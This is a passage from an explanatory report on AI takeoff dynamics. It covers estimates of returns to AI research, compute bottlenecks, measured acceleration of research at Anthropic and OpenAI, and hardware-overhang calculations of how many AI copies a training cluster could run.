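| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it. The estimates also overlap in their sources. Davidson and Houlden say that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on earlier work by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues.

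*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses why the true value of *r* might differ from these estimates. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period they cover, so some of the progress attributed to software may have depended on bigger computers. In that case, *r* would be lower once computing power stopped growing. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools, and including them would raise *r*. Research effort is also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill count the people who have published papers in a field, which leaves out useful work in neighbouring fields.

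The estimates also mostly measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they can run one. Chan and colleagues say it is unknown whether research brings similar returns for both.

### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

AI software can improve by doing the same work with less computing power or by doing work it could not do before. Eth and Davidson measure both on one scale by asking how many extra copies of the AI would speed up research as much as a new ability does. Tadepalli objects that this treats enough weak researchers as equivalent to one strong researcher. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

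Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and people do the rest. Efficiency is how much research AI produces on its tasks per unit of inference compute. Doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing less of another.

An explosion then requires AI's efficiency and the share of tasks it can do to both grow fast enough. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks substitute for each other, if efficiency soared but AI could still do only half of the tasks, even unlimited computing power would raise research output only about sixfold, because the tasks left to people would limit it. If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks, output could reach at most about 370 times its original level.

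Capability alone fails to sustain the acceleration for a different reason. If a laboratory's chips can supply the labour of 1,000 researchers, an AI that learns new kinds of task does not increase that supply, but only divides the same computing power among more tasks.

In symbols, the two conditions are:

- Efficiency: λη > β
- Capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

When the level of AI technology rises by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks left to people shrinks by μ percent. The elasticity σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. Dividing the left side of each condition by the right gives a rate of return, which has to exceed 1.

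Tadepalli compares efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year with growth in research staff of about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Tadepalli estimates the returns for capability from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. Judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. This gives returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The calculation assumes that the lengths of METR's 96 tasks are typical of AI research and that only length makes a task hard for AI. Choosing good research questions may take an expert very little time, but if AI lacks the judgement to do it, capability could be growing more slowly than the calculation suggests.

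Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak to support such an estimate.

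Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Estimates of that rate in Tadepalli's sources range from about 9 percent a year to 3.2-fold a year. On its own, the lowest estimate would give efficiency returns of about 0.1, and the highest about 1.4.

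The figures also cover different periods. The staff figures mostly cover the years since late 2022, while the main efficiency figure covers April 2024 to November 2025.

The model always leaves some tasks to people, so it doesn't describe fully automated research. It treats AI that outperforms every human at a task as only more efficient at that task, so it excludes an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. Most importantly, it omits the computing power that experiments need.

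### Whether researchers can replace experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 percent of its research and development computing power for the final training of models it released and 90 percent for experiments. If AI multiplied the number of researchers without adding any chips, they would all have to share the same computing power for experiments.

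More researchers might still help by designing experiments more carefully and choosing which to run. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. If salaries rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, and a laboratory responds by using 2 percent more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. A value of 0 means that they cannot replace each other at all.

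*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale, shows how the condition for a software intelligence explosion depends on this elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, *r* must still exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, *r* must be higher, for instance above 2 if compute accounts for half of the research effort. If it is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a human research staff of constant size could then produce an explosion without help from AI.

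The following table applies their formula to a laboratory where compute and researchers at first matter equally. It shows how much research effort grows if the laboratory gets far more labour but no more compute.

| Elasticity | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain |
| 0.5 | ×2 | ×2 |
| 0.89 | ×7 | ×70 |
| 1 | ×10 | ×1,000 |
| 2.58 | ×35 | ×320,000 |

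Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort. At an elasticity of 0.89, the ceiling is about 270 times the starting level, which would allow a lot of acceleration before a shortage of compute ended it. At 0.5, effort could at most double.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Their baseline model gives an elasticity of 2.58, so researchers could replace compute fairly easily.

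The other version assumes that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than salaries, even though each computation became cheaper. Under this assumption, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

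Neither result is secure. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the baseline estimate fell from above 1 to 0.89, though they describe the two results as qualitatively similar. They also lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. The ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, and it is very different from the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the same company and year. An error of the same size in every year would not affect the elasticity, but it could be affected if the true ratio changed over time.

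The disagreement is partly about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory could run more of them on the same chips. This doesn't help if experiments have to keep up with the largest models, because the same algorithms make those models more powerful too. Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already predict some results from very small models and might get better at it. If a model a thousandth of the size were informative enough, a laboratory could run a thousand times as many experiments. But that would be a one-time increase. For research to keep accelerating, the AIs would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

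In a 2025 post for the research group Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill called for direct evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest how a laboratory could get it. The laboratory could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. The cheapest method would be to ask research managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both, though their answers would only be guesses. A trial with AI labour seems the most useful, because it would test the kind of researcher that an explosion would rely on.

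### Algorithms that depend on scale

Fixed hardware could also limit what better algorithms achieve. In a 2025 study that Tadepalli summarises, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the differences to the largest models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Of that gain, a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefits depend on scale, and a factor of only about 2.6 came from changes that help at any scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, helps large models much more than small ones.

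Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an extreme case. Let *T* be the computing power used for training, and suppose that a model's capability equals *T* times the smaller of *A* and *T*. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further, even to a million, adds nothing unless *T* also rises. If real algorithms behaved even roughly like this, estimates of *r* from a period of rapid hardware growth would be much too high for a software intelligence explosion.

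However, developers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have them. They had little reason to look for algorithms that make the best use of fixed hardware, and they could not have tested algorithms for computers that did not yet exist. AIs restricted to a fixed set of chips would have good reason to look for algorithms that work well on small training runs, as Cunningham and colleagues say university researchers already do to some extent. Gundlach's result is therefore strong evidence about where past gains came from, but weaker evidence about how much AIs could gain on fixed hardware.

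### Human and data bottlenecks

Cunningham and colleagues treat the loop as three steps. More research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Each step has a strength, which is roughly the percentage gain in its output from a 1 percent gain in its input. Acceleration sustains itself without more people or chips only if the product of the three strengths is above 1. A bottleneck at any step lowers the product, which can start above 1 and later fall below it.

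Amdahl's law applies to the parts of the training software as well as to the share of research left to people. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI improves one of them until it needs almost no computing power. Efficiency roughly doubles, and then progress stops until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of training than others.

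In one test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run. Extra spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer. Agents like these could do much of the easy research without sustaining an explosion.

Turning better algorithms into more capable models also depends on data. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from whether their own attempts succeed. AI research has some of the same advantages, since an agent can change a training program and measure the effect. In biology, testing an idea may require a slow and expensive experiment.

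The three-step loop might therefore accelerate in some subjects and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms without becoming much more useful in the wider economy. A laboratory with such an AI might have an enormous lead on programming tests and still lack the practical abilities that a decisive strategic advantage requires. But a narrow system might discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples, and its progress could then spread quickly to other fields.

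Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that automated AI research would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. They estimate that the actual gain has averaged about 9 percent per point since early 2025, based on the speed-ups that Anthropic's engineers report, which are probably too high. They think the gain is increasing, so today's gain could be above that average.

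### How quick and how large an explosion would be

Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI research were fully automated and nothing else limited progress, it would become ten times faster within about 18 months, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months for training efficiency. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, averaged over three fields of AI, are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. The pace reaches ten times its original level after eight or nine doublings.

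A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Jones's model assumes that it less than doubles the rate, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 1 and *r* is unchanged, the same calculation gives about 23 months instead of 17. The estimate therefore does not depend heavily on λ, although it still requires *r* to stay well above 1.

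The starting pace matters more. Chan and colleagues begin with roughly today's rate of progress, but Eth and Davidson expect automation itself to speed up progress suddenly, because a laboratory could run far more AI researchers than it has human ones. They guess that software would at first double every month or so. From that start, Chan and colleagues' calculation reaches a tenfold pace in under four months.

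A fizzle that starts fast can outpace an explosion that starts slowly. Eth and Davidson consider an *r* of 0.9 and a first doubling that takes only three days. Software would then double about 30 times in the first year, which they count as five years of progress at today's rate. The second year would bring about a year and a half of progress. With Chan and colleagues' figures, *r* is above 1, but software would double fewer than four times in the first year. Whether *r* is above 1 determines whether progress will keep accelerating, but a laboratory could gain a dangerous lead in either case.

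The equations don't determine how large an explosion would get. In Chan and colleagues' example, software is several hundred times as efficient when progress reaches ten times its original pace, and the modelled efficiency becomes infinite about two months later. Eth and Davidson point out that a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs and can pass signals only so fast, so *r* must eventually fall below 1. They think software could plausibly improve by a very large amount before that happened. Davidson and Houlden's model therefore includes the distance to the limits of software, along with the initial speed-up and the returns to research.

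All these estimates assume fixed hardware, but a company with rapidly improving AI would probably earn more and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop adds to the strength of the first. If software alone contributed 0.8 and the extra computing power contributed 0.3, the total of 1.1 would be enough to sustain acceleration. The process would be slower, though, because the company would have to wait for the chips and for somewhere to run them.

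## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Leading laboratories already use AI for much of their research, so there is now some direct evidence on whether it makes them faster. This evidence covers the share of research tasks that AI completes and the rate at which models improve. Even if AI completes a high share of tasks, that rate may not keep rising by itself.

AI can automate a large share of a project's tasks without speeding up the project much. Suppose a project has ten tasks that take a researcher two hours each and ten that take six hours each, or 80 hours in total. AI then learns to do the ten short tasks, and the researcher spends half an hour checking each result. AI now does half of the tasks, but the project still takes 65 hours, so it is only 1.23 times as fast. If the researcher also has to wait 80 hours for training runs to finish, the total falls from 160 hours to 145,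 a speed-up of about 10 percent.

Even a large speed-up may happen only once, if the extra research does not outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### Tasks that AI completes

Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. This figure depends on how the company divides up its work and how much help it counts as high-level supervision.

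OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes an AI classifier that examines the tasks researchers give to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs. The classifier estimates how long each task would take a person and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, says that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. The rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. Results varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article about the same report.

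| Type of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

These success rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they do not mean that AI does 46 percent of OpenAI's research. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The figures understate the improvement if researchers now delegate harder tasks, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail.

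The models' measured rate of improvement has risen much less than task success, which doubled. According to iXBT, OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17 percent faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures cover different models and periods, though, and research done in October may not affect a finished model for months.

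One reason may be that people still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some who worked on the main stage of training said they had developed ideas with an agent.

### Lines of code and staff estimates

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

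In July 2026, METR used several standard economic models to calculate how much a researcher's total output would grow if they produced eight times as much code. In one model, if coding took half of the researcher's time before AI, output grows with the square root of the amount of code, which gives a factor of about 2.8. Every model gave a factor above 2. But METR assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and AI may write longer programs for the same task.

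Staff estimates are much higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. In May 2026, METR also cited an earlier finding that people overestimated AI's effect on how long their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average.

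*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests a more precise way to read such claims. On this reading, AI makes a company's labour four times as fast if the company would be just as happy to have no AI but technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour. The speedup has to cover meetings, thinking and writing as well as code. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level.

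OpenAI similarly asked its staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount or, when asked separately about computing power, 30 percent of that. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The answers are still guesses about a hypothetical trade, but respondents had to weigh AI against something they valued, and the result is far below 12.

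Controlled trials would be better, but they are getting harder to run. METR reported in February 2026 that its trials of AI's effect on software developers were missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. The trials were probably also missing the developers who used AI most. METR therefore thinks its estimate of the effect is too low, and expects the problem to get worse as AI improves.

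### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR had much better access to data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal records for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. The evidence included test scores for unreleased models, training compute, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to METR's list, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

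METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

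The result depends partly on unreleased models. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer internal models. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, or slightly more if AI already helped during the earlier period. This is consistent with Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). But METR thinks the risk report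 understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

METR's own figure could be too high for several reasons. The index favours tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on less clearly defined work may be slower. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually low. Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI assistance. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when laboratories started to develop reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, too. But its figure could be too low if AI has since taken over more of the research.

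Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and a detailed description of the data it had seen. METR could still publish its conclusions and say when they relied on the removed evidence. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal (*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary on uncutnews.ch).

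In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, writing that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The concern is reasonable, but the cuts leave the strongest evidence with the company under study.

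METR is not entirely independent of the industry. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies it works with give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Anthropic invited METR to do the study while preparing to sell shares to the public. Evidence of rapid progress might attract investors, but it might also draw scrutiny from regulators.

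### Whether AI chooses good experiments

People could remain a bottleneck if AI can run experiments but cannot decide which ones are worth doing. Researchers call this judgement "research taste". *TasteVal*, a 2026 paper by Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research, tested part of it on eight open-ended problems in AI research.

The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. The 24 human experts worked the same way, without AI help in designing experiments. Every attempt had up to 40 hours on one AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best human attempt on each problem and calculated how much less computing time the model needed to reach the same score.

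The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a wide confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At 2.3 times, it could match 40 hours of their experiments in about 17 hours. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Final scores did not accelerate in this way, but doubled about every 14.6 months throughout the period. Both trends can occur together because progress slows during an attempt. Suppose an expert reaches 95 percent of their final score after 20 hours and takes another 20 hours to gain the rest. A model that scores 5 percent higher at every stage would match the expert's final result in about half the time. A small improvement in results can therefore look like a large improvement in efficiency. Which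 matters more depends on whether a laboratory needs better discoveries or the same discoveries sooner.

TasteVal also gives researchers an unusually clear measure of success. On versions of four problems that lacked this measure, two models were about half as efficient, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but none of the human solutions did either, so this is weak evidence that people are more original.

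The models did not have to choose which problems to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing that choice by comparing more than 90,000 AI research proposals with papers that researchers in the same areas later published. The AIs did about 26 percent as well as human researchers at matching the work those papers cited, and 18 percent as well at matching the papers' ideas. They had more trouble finding specific approaches than general directions. However, the test treats human researchers' choices as the standard, so an AI gets no credit for a good idea that nobody else pursued.

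### Weak recursion, strong recursion and compute

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, distinguishes weak from strong recursion. Recursion is weak, roughly, if AI helps people build better AI, and strong if AI can keep improving AI at an accelerating pace without them. The evidence so far fits weak recursion. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training.

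People disagree about how soon this could change. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full automation of AI research less than a year away. Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation from which METR developed, shortened his forecasts in late 2026. So did the AI Futures Project, which is led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee.

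Such forecasts depend heavily on a few inputs. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's model, the probability that improvements in research taste alone would sustain an explosion rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as quickly in large laboratory projects as on their single-chip problems.

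Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws the opposite lesson from OpenAI's data. The tasks that agents complete reliably inside the company are much shorter than forecasts based on benchmarks imply, and Naam says the gap is growing. This is a good reason not to use benchmark results as a measure of ordinary research. But the same data show rapid improvement, with agents' success rate on OpenAI's longer tasks rising from 13 to 35 percent in seven months.

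Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, emphasises revenue, which pays for more compute, and calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. However, the AI agents that do research also need compute to run. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents rose from just over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 a day in October. Spending cannot quadruple every two months for long. Some of the present speed-up may therefore come from giving research a larger share of chips, and that part would not show that better software can sustain an explosion on fixed hardware.

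Laboratories also need a common measure of progress. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz welcomes the proposal but objects that it covers only the first main stage of training. He also objects that companies' scores are hard to compare because their data differ and their models divide up text differently. These differences would matter less within one laboratory.

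The most informative measurement would be a version of the randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues suggested. A laboratory would randomly give similar research projects either its newest AI or last year's, with the same staff and total compute, including the compute the AIs use. It could then compare how much each group reduced the compute needed to train a model to a given standard. Researchers would probably accept an older AI more readily than none, which would reduce the problem METR had with its trials.

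A single trial would show how much a better AI speeds up research when compute is fixed. If the laboratory repeated the trial with each new generation of AI, it could also see whether the gains were growing fast enough to sustain the acceleration. A steady twofold advantage would support weak recursion. If progress on fixed compute kept accelerating as AI took over the work that people still do, that would be much stronger evidence of an explosion than any rise in the number of tasks completed.

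## Hardware overhang and the sudden arrival of many AIs

The number of powerful AIs could rise suddenly even if AI research never keeps speeding itself up. In a hardware overhang, enough computing hardware to run many powerful AIs already exists by the time someone finishes the software. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* adds that people must be able to divert this hardware to the new AIs. Soon after the first such AI, there would probably be a great many. If the software instead arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare until computing gets cheaper.

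### Unused ideas and pauses

Writers on AI also use "overhang" for ideas that nobody has applied yet. An existing model might do much more with a better scaffold, or with a training method that researchers have published but no laboratory has tried on a large scale. Applying such an idea makes each AI more capable or reduces the computing power it needs. Spare hardware instead lets its owner run more copies of the same AI, or run them faster. If an AI comes to need less computing power and there are also spare chips, the two effects on the number of copies multiply.

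A pause in AI development could also build up unused computing power. Suppose governments ban training runs above a certain size for two years, but factories keep making chips. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that rate, it would grow ninefold during the pause. When the ban ended, a developer could train a model with nine times as much compute as before, without first building and testing models of the sizes in between. This might produce a more capable AI as well as more copies. But the stock would grow more slowly if the ban made chips less profitable to buy.

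### Shulman and Sandberg's argument

Moravec, Solomonoff and others predicted human-level AI before 2060. They argued that processors more powerful than the human brain would become cheap within several decades, and that the software would follow within another two decades. Critics usually attacked the claim about software, since people can have fast computers without knowing how to program a mind. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) asked what kind of takeoff to expect if the critics were right.

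Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about their talk, compares two cases. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest computer its makers can afford, leaving little computing power for more copies. The AI population can then grow only as fast as hardware does. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving for years after it is powerful enough to run a human-level AI. When someone finds the missing insight, they can immediately run many copies, or a much faster or larger AI.

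The size of the overhang depends on how far the software lags behind the hardware. If the software arrives *d* years after the hardware for one AI became affordable, and computing power per dollar doubles every τ years, the same budget will pay for 2^(*d*/τ) copies. With a doubling time of two years, a delay of 20 years gives 1,024 copies and a delay of 30 years gives 32,768. With no delay, the budget pays for one copy at first and two copies two years later.

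Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early takeoff that is gradual at first, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He thought it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth.

When Shulman and Sandberg wrote in 2010, the evidence seemed to favour the pessimists. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but AI had not improved as radically. Developers have since found that larger training runs reliably produce better models. According to Epoch AI, they have increased the training compute of leading language models about fivefold a year since 2020. They would hardly have paid for this if only missing ideas were holding AI back, so AI now looks closer to the hardware-limited case than it did in 2010.

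Their argument also makes faster chips look more dangerous. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of a later chapter of Bostrom's book, lists a larger overhang among the likely effects of hardware progress, along with AI that arrives earlier and that developers understand less well. Sandberg considered slowing Moore's law but doubted that anyone would want to. He also considered working harder on the software, so that AI would arrive before too much hardware had accumulated. But if software development were easy to speed up, someone would probably have done it already.

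### Whether a takeoff could be late and smooth

A late takeoff could be smooth if hardware caused the delay. AI might need far more computing power than people expect, or chips might stop getting cheaper. In either case, the first human-level AI might use all the hardware its makers could afford, whether it arrived in 2030 or 2080. Shulman and Sandberg exclude this possibility by assuming that hardware soon becomes cheap enough and keeps improving.

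They also assume the software is either missing or finished, but programmers might reach human level through many small improvements. Each version would do a little more work than the last, and its owners would use some of the spare hardware to run it. The first human-level version might also be very inefficient. If there were enough hardware to run a thousand copies of a well-designed AI, but the first version needed all of it, the takeoff would begin with one copy.

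How long the takeoff then stayed smooth would depend on how quickly the software became more efficient. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the computing power each copy needed fell at that rate, the hardware that first ran one AI could run a thousand after about two years and eight months, which would be a fast takeoff even without a sudden jump.

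Sandberg gave another reason to doubt that late takeoffs must be sharp, though he did not use it that way. He thought AI had progressed slowly because research contains steps that people can't do in parallel, so 10,000 people working for one year probably could not achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten. If so, large numbers of AIs doing research would face the same obstacle. The number of AIs could rise sharply while research on making them more intelligent continued at a moderate pace, at least until the AIs could think much faster than people.

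Shulman and Sandberg's case for a sharp late takeoff is therefore strongest if one insight turns weak AI into efficient human-level AI. A weakness in their case for a gradual early takeoff is the assumption that running the first AI would take nearly all the available hardware. With today's methods, training takes far more computing power than running one copy, so even a developer that has spent everything on hardware can run many copies once training ends.

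### How many copies a training cluster could run

The number of copies, *N*, is:

*N* = available inference compute / compute per copy

Both quantities are measured in operations per second. Earlier writers based the compute per copy on estimates of the human brain's capacity. Moravec put this at about 10¹⁴ operations per second and Bostrom at about 10¹⁷, so their estimates of *N* for the same hardware would differ by a factor of a thousand. Researchers can calculate the compute per copy of a language model directly.

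In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model with 10²⁷ operations over 90 days. The largest training run on Epoch AI's list used about half as many, 5 × 10²⁶. Ninety days contain 7.8 million seconds, so the cluster performs about 1.3 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second.

The model has 10¹² active parameters, meaning those it uses for each token (a word or part of a word). As a rule of thumb, producing a token takes two operations per active parameter, or 2 × 10¹² operations. At 10 tokens a second, about three times the speed of ordinary speech, each copy needs 2 × 10¹³ operations a second. The cluster performs 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations a second, enough for 6.4 million copies.

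The model's size cancels out of this calculation if the developer spends all the training compute on reading text. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token read, three times as many as producing a token takes. A cluster that trained a model on *D* tokens in *T* seconds can therefore produce about 3*D*/*T* tokens a second with it. The population is large because training requires so much text, 170 trillion tokens in the example. If an AI could learn as much from a thousandth of the text, its developer would have a much smaller cluster for running copies.

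The figure of 6.4 million is too high for several reasons. One is that chips generally perform fewer useful operations per second when they produce text than during training, because they have to keep fetching the model's parameters from memory. If they perform a quarter as many, the figure falls to 1.6 million.

Memory may limit the number of copies further. Suppose the cluster has 320,000 Nvidia H100 chips in groups of 32, and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. The model's parameters take up 1,000 of each group's 2,560 gigabytes, and all the copies on the group can share them. But each copy needs its own memory for the text it is working on. If that takes 20 gigabytes per copy, 78 copies fit on each group and 780,000 on the whole cluster. Many models also have parameters that are inactive for any given token but must still be in memory. With another 10¹² of these, only 280,000 copies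 would fit.

The developer will also want chips for its customers and its next model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. The last row of the table shows the case where the developer keeps half of the cluster for other work.

| Correction | Copies that can run |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4 million |
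| A quarter as many useful operations as in training | 1.6 million |
| 20 gigabytes of working memory per copy | 780,000 |
| Half of the cluster kept for other work | 390,000 |

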